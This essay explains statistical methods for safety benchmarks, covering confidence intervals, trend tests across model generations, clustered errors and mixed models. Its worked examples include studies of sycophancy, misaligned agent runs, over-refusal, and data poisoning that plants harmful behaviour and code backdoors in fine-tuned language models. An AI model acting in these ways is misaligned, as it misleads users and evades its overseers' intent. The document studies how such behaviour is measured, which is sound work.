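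Later work has corrected this method for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually far too small when there are fewer than a few hundred items. Under that theorem, averages of many independent items follow a bell curve. If a model passes all 40 scenarios, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that fails 7% of such scenarios in the long run would still pass 40 in a row about once in 18 attempts. Wilson's interval, an older method that handles extreme scores better, runs from 91% to 100% for this result.

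### Asking the same question again

A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Averaging *K* answers to each item reduces this part of the noise, but not the part that comes from having drawn these items and not others. In Miller's formula, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between items} + \frac{\text{variance within items}}{K}\right)$$

Miller gives an example in which the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance within items is 1/6. With 400 items, the standard error is 2.5 points with one answer per item, 1.8 with four, and 1.4 with unlimited answers. An analyst who counted the four answers per item as 1,600 separate items would report a standard error of 1.25 points, which is below the 1.4-point minimum for 400 items.

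Which noise matters depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise, and points out that only prediction noise matters for a claim about these specific questions. For a claim about harmful requests in general, data noise matters too.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, unless the analyst wants to study the model at that setting. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between items. In safety tests it can also hide rare failures, since a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten may never give it at temperature zero.

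Reruns are particularly important when the test is a conversation, because small differences early on can lead to very different endings. Gautam and colleagues tested models on eight Norwegian scenarios and compared the averages of fewer runs with the average of ten. For safety-trained models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a scale of 100, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. They conclude that ten runs determine the score to within about a point. This looks too optimistic, because the ten-run average includes the nine runs being compared with it. If single runs typically differ from it by 8.3 points, the average of ten independent runs still has a standard error of at least 8.3/√10, or 2.6 points.

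### Comparing models item by item

When two models answer the same items, an analyst can compare their scores item by item. Some items are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores.

In the twelve-model example, family C's score rises from 49% at generation 0 to 56% at generation 1. If the two models had answered separate sets of 400 requests, the standard error of the seven-point difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 3.5 points. The 95% interval would run from 0.1 to 13.9 points.

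Now suppose both models answered the same 400 requests. The newer model handled 48 requests safely that the older one had failed, and failed 20 that the older one had handled safely. The other 332 results didn't change. Each request has a difference of 1, −1 or 0. The average difference is 28/400 = 0.07, and the variance is 68/400 − 0.07² = 0.165. The standard error is √(0.165/400), or 2.0 points, and the interval narrows to between 3 and 11 points.

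This gain requires no more data if the analyst has kept the score for each item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* adds that the gain can be much larger when prediction noise exceeds data noise, and that paired comparisons can then detect differences several times smaller. Analysts can't get this gain from published averages alone, which is a good reason to release item-level results.

### Responses that aren't independent

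All these formulas require independent items or independent pairs. Safety benchmarks often violate this requirement by including several rewordings or translations of the same harmful request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions carry less information than ten unrelated requests.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within each group of related items. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

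The design effect gives a quick estimate of the damage. Suppose responses come in groups of *m*, and any two responses in a group have correlation ρ, known as the intraclass correlation. Each response then overlaps by ρ with *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In the Gemini audit, Keough put 350 prompts to eight model versions under three conditions: no system prompt, the short instruction and a longer reasoning procedure. With a few gaps and some reruns, this produced 8,830 responses, or about 25 per prompt. Even an intraclass correlation by prompt of 0.171 gives a design effect of 1 + 24.2 × 0.171, or about 5.15, so the 8,830 responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The original confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of √5.15, or about 2.3.

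That correction suits an average over all the responses better than a comparison between generations. Every generation answered every prompt, so much of the prompts' shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison, just as it does between two models. Keough therefore also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the three generations on each prompt and checks whether the rankings differ consistently across the 350 prompts. They did, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³. Without a system prompt, average sycophancy was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0, so chance in the choice of prompts does not plausibly explain Gemini 2.5's higher score.

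### More items don't add models

With enough items, an analyst can know each model's score almost exactly. In a four-generation family tested on 400 items, independent errors of 2.3 points in each score give the slope a standard error of about 1 point per generation. With 40,000 items, that standard error falls to 0.1.

But the models may not lie on a straight line even if their scores have no measurement error. Two of family A's scores, for example, are three points from its line. More test items would show whether those departures are real, but wouldn't remove them if they were. How far the next generation's score might be from the line depends on how much models vary around it, and four models provide little information about that, however long the test is.

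Keeman and Keeman had 2,100 scored responses from their three OpenAI models and sensibly averaged the ten in each conversation, leaving 70 conversations per model. These weren't fully independent either, because they came from 14 scenarios run five times each. The average score for detecting a user in crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 8.93 for o4-mini and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini (p = 0.001).

That p-value is evidence that these three models differ in conversations of this kind. But a test of whether later models do better has a sample size of only three models. Three scores have only six possible orders, so even a steady rise has a two-sided p-value of 2/6, or 0.33, no matter how many scenarios are added.

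## Testing the slope within one model family

Family A's scores of 61, 70, 69 and 78 rise by 5 points per generation. The usual way to judge whether chance could explain the rise is a t-test, which compares the slope with its standard error.

### The t-test on family A

The test starts from the residuals, the vertical distances between the scores and the fitted line. Family A's are −1, +3, −3 and +1, and their squares add up to 20. Fitting a line means estimating two numbers, its slope and its height, so four scores leave only two independent pieces of information about the scatter around it. Statisticians call these degrees of freedom. The typical scatter is

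$$s = \sqrt{\frac{20}{4-2}} = 3.16$$

and the standard error of the slope is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}} = \frac{3.16}{\sqrt{5}} = 1.41$$

The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, 5/1.41 = 3.54. With two degrees of freedom, Student's t distribution gives a two-tailed p-value, which counts both rises and falls, of 0.072. This is not significant at the 0.05 level. Counting only improvements would halve the p-value, but that choice needs its own justification.

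The 95% confidence interval is the slope plus or minus 4.30 standard errors, or from −1.1 to 11.1 points per generation. Family A's scores are therefore compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of 11 points per generation. The multiplier is more than twice the large-sample value of 1.96 because two degrees of freedom give only a rough estimate of how much the models scatter around the line.

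The slope can't be tested with only two models, because a line through two points fits them perfectly and leaves no scatter to measure. Li and colleagues had only an older and a newer model in each family, so they compared the two scenario by scenario. This can show that one model is worse than the other, but not that the family has a trend. They treated the worsening in the Grok and GPT families as their main finding about change over time, and four of the other changes as within sampling noise.

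### What the t-test assumes

The t-test assumes the true trend is a straight line. If the trend is curved, the residuals tend to have one sign at both ends of the series and the opposite sign in the middle.

The test also assumes that the errors are independent, so knowing that one model scored above the line doesn't help predict whether the next one will. When the errors are not independent, residuals with the same sign usually come in long runs.

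The third assumption is that the scatter is equally wide everywhere. Percentages often violate it, because the item noise in a score on 400 requests is 2.5 points at 50% but only 0.7 at 98%. When the assumption fails, the residuals on a plot fan out or narrow.

Finally, the errors should roughly follow a bell curve. One residual much larger than the rest, or a long tail on one side, suggests that they don't.

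Patricio and Baudisch (2026), in *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, ran these checks on a well-known line from another field, fitted to the highest national life expectancy for women in each of 190 years. Neighbouring residuals had a correlation of 0.73, so the errors were far from independent. The scatter also narrowed over time, with the calendar year accounting for 16% of the variation in the squared residuals. The residuals' departure from a normal distribution was small, although the formal test decisively rejected normality. Patricio and Baudisch note that with so many data points the tests detect even negligible departures, so they report the size of each one.

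In a family of four models, the residuals reveal little about any of these assumptions, so passing a formal check offers little reassurance. An analyst has to justify the assumptions using what is known about the models and the benchmark.

### Shuffling the scores

A permutation test compares the observed slope with the slopes that family A's scores would give in each of their 24 possible orders. It doesn't assume a normal distribution.

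The steepest order is 61, 69, 70, 78, with a slope of 5.2. The observed order is next at 5.0, and the third steepest has a slope of 3.6. Two of the 24 orders therefore have a slope at least as large as the observed one, which gives a one-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Also counting declines that are at least as steep doubles the p-value to 0.167.

The t-test gave a smaller p-value because its bell-curve assumption adds information beyond the four scores, and that assumption can't be checked from so few scores. The permutation test doesn't need the assumption, but four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so its p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042, for a one-sided test and 0.083 for a two-sided test. A fifth model raises the number of orders to 120 and lowers the two-sided minimum to 0.017, so a two-sided permutation test needs at least five generations to reach the 0.05 level.

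Ten models can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and analysts usually try a few thousand random orders. The p-value then can't be much below one divided by the number of orders tried.

### When only the order matters

The Mann-Kendall test compares the scores in every pair of models and counts how often the newer model scores higher. Family A has six pairs. The newer model scores higher in five and lower in one (generation 2 scored 69, against generation 1's 70), so the test statistic is 5 − 1 = 4. Four of the 24 possible orders of the scores have a statistic at least this high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.167. This is twice the p-value for the slope, because Mann-Kendall uses only the direction of each difference and so doesn't take into account that the one reversal was a single point.

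Analysts usually report this test with the Theil-Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between every pair of models. For family A, the six slopes are −1, 4, 4, 5.67, 9 and 9, so the Theil-Sen slope is 4.8 points per generation, close to the least-squares slope of 5.

Mann-Kendall is the better choice when the scores rise or fall steadily but not in a straight line, when the gaps between scores have no clear meaning (as with severity ratings from 0 to 5), or when one odd model would dominate a fitted line. It resists an odd model only if the series is reasonably long. In a family of four, one bad score affects three of the six pairs and can still move the median a long way, while in a family of eight it affects seven of 28.

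A rank test would work well for the steady Claude and GPT trends that Nakao and Takemoto found. But if a family's scores improve and then worsen, both a rank test and a straight-line fit may show no trend, so the analyst should plot the scores and describe the reversal.

### Scores near the ceiling

A straight line fitted to percentage scores can predict values above 100. Suppose another family scores 80, 92, 97 and 99 in generations 0 to 3. The least-squares slope is 6.2 points per generation, and the fitted line reaches 101.3 at generation 3 and 107.5 at generation 4. The residuals are negative at both ends and positive in the middle, which is a sign that the trend is curved.

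Logistic regression avoids the impossible values by fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bx$$

Here *p* is the chance of handling a request safely and *x* is the generation. In this family, the odds of a safe response are 4, 11.5, 32 and 99, so they roughly triple with each generation, even though the gains in percentage points shrink sharply. Both descriptions of progress are correct, so the choice of scale belongs in the analysis plan.

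Analysts usually fit logistic regression to individual responses, which makes it easy to overstate the evidence for a trend. An ordinary logistic regression on Family A's 4 × 400 = 1,600 responses gives *b* = 0.238 with a standard error of 0.049, so the odds of a safe response rise by about 27% per generation. The p-value is about one in a million, whereas the t-test on the same scores gave 0.072.

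The regression assumes that models deviate from the fitted curve only because of which items happened to be on the test. It ignores real differences between models that also move them off the curve, so its tiny p-value overstates the evidence for a trend across generations.

One repair is to increase the standard error to reflect how much more the models scatter than item noise alone would predict. For family A, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance expected from item noise is 1.97. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of that ratio raises it to 0.069, and a t distribution with two degrees of freedom then gives a p-value of 0.075. Logistic regression and the t-test agree once the unit of analysis is the model rather than the response.

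In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked language models to rate their own states, such as happiness, from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes, which estimate the same states from a model's internal activity. They then tested whether the results changed with size across three LLaMA models and four Gemma models. In LLaMA, the link between the rating and the probe just after the question grew stronger with size, though not at every step, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. That p-value accounts for variation among the conversations, which covered 100 topics, but not for the choice of models. They acknowledge that their size trends "rest on few points per family".

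An overall average can also hide ceilings and floors within a benchmark. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, many models scored below 0.10 for requests about automated decision-making, while nearly all scored above 0.75 for those about non-consensual nudity. A trend in the average would come mostly from the categories where scores can still change. A benchmark can still measure improvement when the average is high. The best model on *HelpBench*, GPT 5.0, averaged 87% but scored below 65% on 156 of its 2,250 responses.

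Published series often stop just before the ceiling becomes visible. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reviewed how three model families reported results on reasoning benchmarks and found that once a family did well on a benchmark, its developers tended to use it less often or drop it for later models. If safety benchmarks follow the same pattern, a line fitted to the published scores describes the steep part of the curve and misses the flat part. Running the old benchmark on the newer models would fix this, if those models are still available.

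### When a model passes everything

Logistic regression can break down when nearly all the responses are safe. If every model passes every item, there is no variation from which to estimate a slope. If generation 0 fails a few items and all the later models pass everything, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of the slope is infinite, a problem called separation. Separation does not occur if only the last model passes everything and the earlier models each have both passes and failures.

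Both problems appeared when Yang and Wang tested models on impossible engineering designs. They fitted a logistic curve for each of 12 models on each of two types of problem, steel beams and spinning disks, using how far a design exceeded its physical limit as the predictor instead of generation. In seven of the 24 fits, the outcome did not vary because the model rejected every impossible design (six fits) or none (one). Two more fits ended in separation, and only 15 produced an ordinary slope.

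GPT-6-Astra rejected 33 of 34 impossible disks, and the software returned a slope of 193. GPT-6-Sol rejected 17 of 18, and its slope was −20. These slopes only show where the software stopped searching. Each depended on a single accepted design, and permutation tests gave p-values of 0.057 and 0.45, respectively. A finite estimate can be almost as uninformative. Opus 5 rejected one beam out of 20, which gave a slope of 17 with a p-value of 0.35.

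When a curve can't be estimated, the counts can still be reported. In a separate set of curve fits, Yang and Wang marked these cases "not estimable" and gave the raw rate with a Wilson interval. Opus 5.5 missed none of 36 impossible beams, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 10%. For a model that passes all 400 requests in the twelve-model example's benchmark, the interval would run from 99.0% to 100%, so the true pass rates of two models with perfect scores could still differ by almost a point.

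Yang and Wang also used a summary that doesn't require a curve: the smallest violation level at which a model rejects at least half of the designs and also does so at every larger level. Someone comparing model generations could similarly report the first generation for which every model in that generation and all later ones scores at least 95%, provided the plan specified that threshold.

Penalised regression, such as Firth's method, produces a finite slope by shrinking extreme estimates towards zero. The slope then depends partly on the penalty, so an analyst should check whether another reasonable penalty changes the conclusion. Harder test items are a better solution, though using them starts a new series of scores.

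### Models that inherit from their predecessors

Successive models in a family often share training data, methods and staff. If one generation is unusually safe for its place in the series, the next may be too. This positive serial dependence usually makes the standard error of a slope too small. It also undermines the permutation and Mann-Kendall tests, because the possible orders of the scores are no longer equally likely when there is no trend.

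The Durbin-Watson statistic is a common check for whether errors are independent. It is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 when errors are independent and near 0 when neighbouring errors are very similar. For the life-expectancy line it was 0.49.

For family A the differences between neighbouring residuals are 4, −6 and 4, so the statistic is (16 + 36 + 16)/20 = 3.4. This does not rule out positive dependence, because a family with four equally spaced scores cannot fail the check. Positive dependence would show up as a statistic below 2, but with four such scores the statistic always lies between 2 and 3.4, since fitting the line removes any slow drift that would make neighbours alike.

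The alternative is to check how much the conclusion depends on assuming independence. At the opposite extreme, each model starts from its predecessor's score and adds its own gain, so good and bad luck accumulate. The natural estimate is then the average gain. Family A's gains are 9, −1 and 9, which average 5.7 with a standard error of 3.3, and a t-test on them gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.23. The right p-value probably lies between this and the 0.072 from the fitted line, but four models are too few to determine where.

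### Slopes, average gains and records

The slope of a line and the average gain differ even on the same data. A derivation by Patricio and Baudisch shows why. Rewritten for a family of *n* equally spaced models, it makes the least-squares slope a weighted average of the *n* − 1 gains, where the *j*-th gain has weight

$$w_j = \frac{6j(n-j)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With four models, the weights on the three gains are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Family A's slope is 0.3 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 9 = 5, while the plain average of its gains is 5.7. Gains in the middle of the series get the most weight because they raise about half of the points relative to the other half. In long series, the slope and the average gain can differ greatly. For example, the line fitted to record life expectancy rises by about 0.25 years per year, but the average annual gain was 0.18 years.

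The same accumulation can create false turning points. Many researchers have read the apparent flattening of record life expectancy since the early 2010s as a slowdown. Patricio and Baudisch modelled the yearly gains and put the probability that the average gain had changed at any point since 1836 at about 7%, but they found strong evidence that the gains had become more regular. An analyst who sees a bend in a safety trend should look at the gains from one model to the next before concluding that progress has slowed.

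Plotting only the models that set a new record adds a separate bias, because a record can't go down. In family B, generations 0 and 2 set records of 80 and 84. A line through them rises by 2 points per generation, double the slope fitted to all four models. A family with no trend would show a rise too. If its scores scattered independently around a fixed level with *s* = 3.16, the best of the first four models would beat generation 0 by 3.3 points on average.

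*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to detect sudden jumps in AI capability that raises both issues. It fits a line to each company's benchmark scores over a fixed period, then compares the newest frontier model with that company's previous one. Fixing the period is sensible, since steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising the baseline and go undetected. But the method compares a single gain with a slope, and single gains are noisy. If models scatter around their line as family A's do, the gain between neighbours varies by 3.16 × √2, or about 4.5 points, even when the trend is constant. The proposal's threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months leaves some room for this noise. It leaves less room when a company's trend is slow, because the threshold is then lower.

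### How many generations are enough

For *n* equally spaced models, the sum of squares in the standard error formula equals *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, so

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

With *s* = 3.16, this gives 1.41 points for four generations and 0.49 for eight. The multiplier from the t distribution also shrinks with each additional generation.

| Generations | Standard error of the slope | Multiplier for 95% interval | Smallest slope significant at 0.05, two-tailed |
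|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.18 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 2.78 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.31 | 0.8 |

The power of a test is its chance of producing a significant result when there is a real trend of a given size. If the true slope were 5 points per generation, a two-tailed t-test would have about 48% power with four generations and 90% with five. If it were 3 points, power would be about 24% with four generations. Exceeding 80% would take six generations for a slope of 3 points and 11 for a slope of 1 point. Family A's failure to reach significance is therefore weak evidence against a trend, since a family with a true slope of 5 points would miss significance about half the time.

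These figures assume that the scatter stays the same and the errors are independent, so they are optimistic for closely related models. They also assume that each new model extends the series. Most of the gain in precision comes from covering a longer span, so filling the gaps between generations with minor releases helps less. Eight evenly spaced models from generation 0 to generation 3 would give a standard error of 1.14, compared with 0.49 for eight full generations.

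## Comparing and pooling slopes across families

Family A's scores rise by 5 points per generation and family B's by 1. Both slopes are uncertain, so concluding that A's developer is making faster progress requires testing the difference between them.

### When one slope is significant and another isn't

The most common mistake is to test each family separately and then compare which trends are significant. In the twelve-model example, the scores scatter by the same amount around all three lines, so every slope has a standard error of 1.41 points. The two-tailed p-values are 0.072 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.17 for C. At the 0.10 threshold that some analysts use, A's trend is significant and B's is not, and an analyst might then report that the two families differ.

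Two slopes don't necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) gives an example of two studies with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily produce it.

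The right test divides the difference between the slopes by its own standard error. When two estimates are independent, their squared standard errors add up:

$$t = \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{1.41^2 + 1.41^2}} = \frac{4}{2} = 2.0$$

Each family contributes two degrees of freedom, so the test has four, and the two-tailed p-value is 0.12. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes runs from −1.6 to 9.6 points per generation, so Family A may be improving almost 10 points per generation faster than Family B, or slightly slower.

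An F-test can compare all three slopes at once by checking how much better the lines fit when each family has its own slope. The squared residuals add up to 100 with a shared slope of 3 and to 60 with separate slopes, so the two extra slopes reduce the total by an average of 20 each. The residual variance is 60 divided by the six remaining degrees of freedom, or 10. The ratio of 20 to 10 gives a p-value of 0.22, so these twelve scores don't show that the families improve at different rates. Testing each pair of families separately can require many more tests (45 for ten families), and the analysis plan's correction for multiple tests then has to cover them all.

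The same mistake is easy to make with the results of Li and colleagues. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the share of misaligned runs rose by 14.9 points (interval 4.9 to 26.2). In the small Qwen family, it rose by 4.5 points (interval −11.8 to 21.2). Only the GPT interval excludes zero, but the data don't show that GPT worsened more than Qwen. The two increases differ by 10.4 points, and if their errors are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −9 to 30, which includes zero.

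The changes in two families can also differ significantly when one of them is not significant on its own. Li and colleagues compared a small and a large model in each of two families, over 80 runs. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model misbehaved in 10 runs where the smaller one had behaved safely, and the reverse happened in 4, which chance could explain (p = 0.18). For Qwen3.6, the counts were 1 and 13. The misalignment rate therefore rose with size by 7.5 percentage points in gpt-oss and fell by 15 in Qwen3.6. The difference of 22.5 points has a standard error of roughly 6 points, or at most 9 after allowing for each scenario appearing twice. This is evidence that the change from the smaller to the larger model differed between these two pairs, although the two Qwen models may differ in more than size.

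Checking whether two intervals overlap is no more reliable. The interval for the misalignment rate is 48.7% to 76.2% for Grok-4.20 and 30.0% to 57.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. These overlap, but the interval for the difference, 5.2 to 32.9 percentage points, excludes zero. Both models were tested on the same 40 scenarios, so much of the variation from scenario difficulty cancels out in the difference.

### Three ways to pool the twelve models

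An analyst may care more about whether the families improve at all than about which one improves fastest. There are several ways to combine the twelve scores. The three below all give a slope of 3 points per generation, but analysts use them to answer different questions.

| Analysis | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Two-tailed p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all twelve scores | 3.12 | 10 | 0.36 | −4.0 to 10.0 |
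| One slope, with a separate height for each family | 0.91 | 8 | 0.011 | 0.9 to 5.1 |
| Average of the three family slopes | 1.15 | 2 | 0.12 | −2.0 to 8.0 |

The single line ignores family, so it shows how well generation number alone predicts a score. It predicts poorly because family B averages 26 points more than family C, and that gap counts as scatter around the line. The p-value isn't trustworthy either, since it assumes twelve independent models and those in the same family clearly resemble each other.

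With a separate intercept for each family, the analysis compares models only within families. This removes the gaps between families and reduces the typical scatter from 12.1 points to 3.5. The p-value of 0.011 is good evidence that scores rose in these three families taken together. It isn't evidence about a fourth family, because the analysis assumes that every family has the same slope and doesn't estimate how much slopes vary.

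Averaging the family slopes takes that variation into account. The slopes are 5, 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of their average is 2/√3 = 1.15. This treats A, B and C as a sample of three from a larger population of families. With only three slopes, the multiplier for the 95% interval is 4.30, as it was for family A alone, and the interval includes zero. Even a significant average would not guarantee that the next family improves. If slopes vary as these three do, the fitted slope of a fourth family with four generations could lie anywhere from −6.9 to 12.9.

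The p-value of 0.011 therefore applies only to families A, B and C, and does not establish that model families in general are improving. Data from more generations would make the slope estimates for these three families more precise, but a claim about families in general requires data from more families.

### When the pooled trend goes the other way

The single line had the right slope in this example only because every family had the same four generations. Families seldom share the same set of values when the predictor is release date.

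Suppose family B's models came out at dates 0 to 3 and family C's at dates 4 to 7. Family B improves by 1 point per step and family C by 3. But a line fitted to all eight scores falls by 4.5 points per step, because family C starts from a much lower level. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen with real models if new developers enter the market with little safety training.

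The size of the reversal follows from a simple formula:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w \, b_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) \, b_{\text{between}}$$

Here *w* is the share of the variation in the predictor that lies within families. The squared date differences sum to 42, of which 10 is within families, so *w* is 0.24. The average slope within families is 2. Between families, the average score falls by 26 points over four steps, a slope of −6.5. The pooled slope is 0.24 × 2 + 0.76 × (−6.5) = −4.5. Fitting a separate intercept for each family removes the between-family part and leaves the within-family slope of 2.

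Pooling can also make a real trend look stronger. Nakao and Takemoto found a correlation of −0.61 between violation rate and release date across 72 models, but the correlation was only −0.40 among the 26 proprietary models and −0.46 among the 46 open-weight ones, though both were significant. The pooled correlation is probably stronger because the proprietary models were much safer (a median violation rate of 23.7%, against 72.8%) and also newer on average, so part of the pooled trend is a difference between two kinds of developer.

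In other cases, pooling hides a relationship. Across the 72 models, violation rate was almost uncorrelated with over-refusal (−0.10), but the correlation was −0.89 within the Claude family and −0.82 within Gemini, each with seven models.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

Many studies use a mixed model, which describes how families vary instead of estimating each family entirely separately. For model *j* in family *i*, it can be written as

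$$y_{ij} = (a + u_i) + (b + v_i)\,x_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The average line has height *a* and slope *b*. Family *i* lies above or below that line by $u_i$, its random intercept, and its slope differs from the average by $v_i$, its random slope. The last term is the scatter of individual models. Analysts usually treat the $u_i$ and $v_i$ as draws from bell curves and estimate the curves' widths.

Claims about families in general require a model with random slopes. In the twelve-model example, the three estimated slopes have a variance of 4. With a standard error of 1.41, chance alone would produce a variance of 2, so the other 2 estimates how much the true slopes vary. A model with random intercepts but no random slopes assumes the true slopes are equal. Its standard error is close to the 0.91 from separate family heights, and its conclusion applies only to the same three families.

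Nakao and Takemoto included only random intercepts. Newer models and larger models were both safer in their data, so they fitted release date and size together to separate the two effects. They used 45 open-weight models in four families, leaving out the one family with a single member. Violation rate fell by 13.0 points for each standard deviation of release date and by 10.5 points for each standard deviation of log size (p < 0.001 for both).

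Nakao and Takemoto estimated that the variance between open-weight families was zero. They conclude that size and recency largely explain the differences between these families, but call the result suggestive because there were only four. The evidence may be even weaker, because the estimate can be zero when families really differ. The software roughly subtracts the variance expected by chance from the observed variance between family averages, and reports zero if the result is negative. With four equally large families, this would happen about 32% of the time even if the real variance were as large as the chance variance. Llama models also kept high violation rates at 70 billion parameters, which suggests that their safety doesn't depend only on size and date.

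With the family variance at zero, the mixed model reduces to an ordinary regression that treats all 45 models as independent. Its tests therefore have 42 degrees of freedom (45 models minus three estimated coefficients). But 14 of the 45 are medical versions that developers fine-tuned from general-purpose models also in the sample. This overlap probably doesn't change the main result. Even if the fine-tuned models had added no information, the standard errors would be about 20% larger and both trends would still be clearly significant.

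The lack of random slopes is a more serious limitation. The trend with release date was steady in some families and irregular in others, and the model's standard errors don't reflect this. Random slopes would have been the right addition in principle, but four families are too few to estimate well how much slopes vary. Reporting each family's slope with its interval would have shown readers how closely the families agree.

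In a second analysis, of all 12,150 individual responses, Nakao and Takemoto gave each model its own random intercept. This avoided the overstated evidence that ordinary logistic regression produced for family A. The estimates were 4.1 standard errors from zero for size and 5.0 for date, close to the 4.2 and 5.6 from the analysis of 45 averages.

### Standard errors with few families

Clustered standard errors are another way to handle related models. Miller recommended them for groups of related test items, and here each family is a cluster. The method combines the errors within each family before squaring them, so errors that push the slope in the same direction aren't treated as independent evidence.

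For the twelve-model example with separate family intercepts, the clustered standard error is 1.15 after the usual adjustment for the number of clusters, which equals the standard error of the average of the three slopes. The slope is 2.6 standard errors from zero. Analysts go wrong when they let the software compare that ratio with a normal distribution, which gives a p-value of 0.009 instead of the 0.12 given by a t distribution on two degrees of freedom.

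Cameron, Gelbach and Miller showed in a 2008 economics paper, *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, that standard clustered tests can find too many false positives when there are between five and thirty clusters. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate might have a 10% rate. With few clusters, the standard error is a rough estimate and tends to be too small.

They found that the wild cluster bootstrap worked much better. It repeatedly flips the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters and refits the line, to see how extreme a result chance can produce. But it also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Three families allow only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs, and since reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six families.

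A regression in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) shows how much the choice of cluster can matter. The study tested whether larger models pick up more undesirable behaviour when fine-tuned on data that includes a small share of harmful examples. It covered 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The regression fitted the increase in undesirable behaviour against the logarithm of model size, with a separate intercept for each series, so a positive slope means that larger models were more vulnerable.

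The clusters are individual models according to the paper's main text, but model series according to the caption of the results table. A later analysis has the same mismatch. If the clusters were the eight series, a cautious analyst would use a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The last column below is calculated this way from the rounded slopes and standard errors for the fifth and final round of training.

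| Dataset | Slope | Standard error | Reported p-value | P-value with 7 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.18 |

For Sentiment Steering, the slope is 0.040/0.017 = 2.35 standard errors from zero. The p-value rises from 0.022 to about 0.05, though it could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06 because the published figures are rounded. The Harmful QA result remains significant. If the clusters were the 24 models instead, the Sentiment Steering p-value would be about 0.03, but the standard errors could then be too small for a claim about other series because they wouldn't fully reflect how much the slope varies between series.

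### One family that changes the answer

The slope varied across families. In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models appeared to be less vulnerable, the opposite of the pooled trend. Bowen and colleagues tested the trend on three datasets after each round of training, which gave 15 results. The trend was significant in 7 of them with Gemma 2 included and in 14 without it, the exception being the first round on Code Backdoor.

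Reporting the result with and without the unusual family, as they did, is good practice when there are few families. In the twelve-model example, the average slope is 3 with all the families, 2 without A and 4 without B. But the analysis without the unusual family can't replace the main one unless there is a reason other than its slope to exclude that family, because removing whichever family disagrees most with the trend always makes the trend more consistent. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the exclusion is relevant if other developers are unlikely to repeat Gemma 2's pattern. That may be true, but the regression can't establish it.

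Another problem is that Bowen and colleagues chose Gemma 2 only because its slope was the most unusual of the eight. The most extreme of several noisy estimates is usually extreme partly by luck, so taking it at face value exaggerates how different the family is.

A common correction is shrinkage, which pulls every family's slope towards the average, noisier slopes further. In the twelve-model example, half of the variance among the slopes is noise, so each slope moves halfway to the average of 3. Family A's estimate falls from 5 to 4, B's rises from 1 to 2, and C's stays at 3.

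After this kind of correction, Gemma 2's slope in the final round was −0.063 for Harmful QA and −0.141 for Sentiment Steering. The estimated probability that the true slope was negative was 0.96 for Harmful QA, above 0.999 for Sentiment Steering, and only 0.64 for Code Backdoor. Bowen and colleagues also tried a method that corrects for selection without assuming that the slopes follow a bell curve. It gave the same −0.141 for Sentiment Steering but −0.122 for Harmful QA, almost twice the first estimate.

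They write that the two methods largely agree, and the methods do mostly agree on the direction of the trend. After the first round on Harmful QA, however, shrinkage gave a probability above 0.999 that the slope was negative, while the other method gave an interval roughly centered on zero, from −0.067 to 0.060. Probabilities that close to 1 are hard to believe when each series has only three models on average. A line through three models leaves one degree of freedom, and clustering by model gives poor standard errors with so few clusters.

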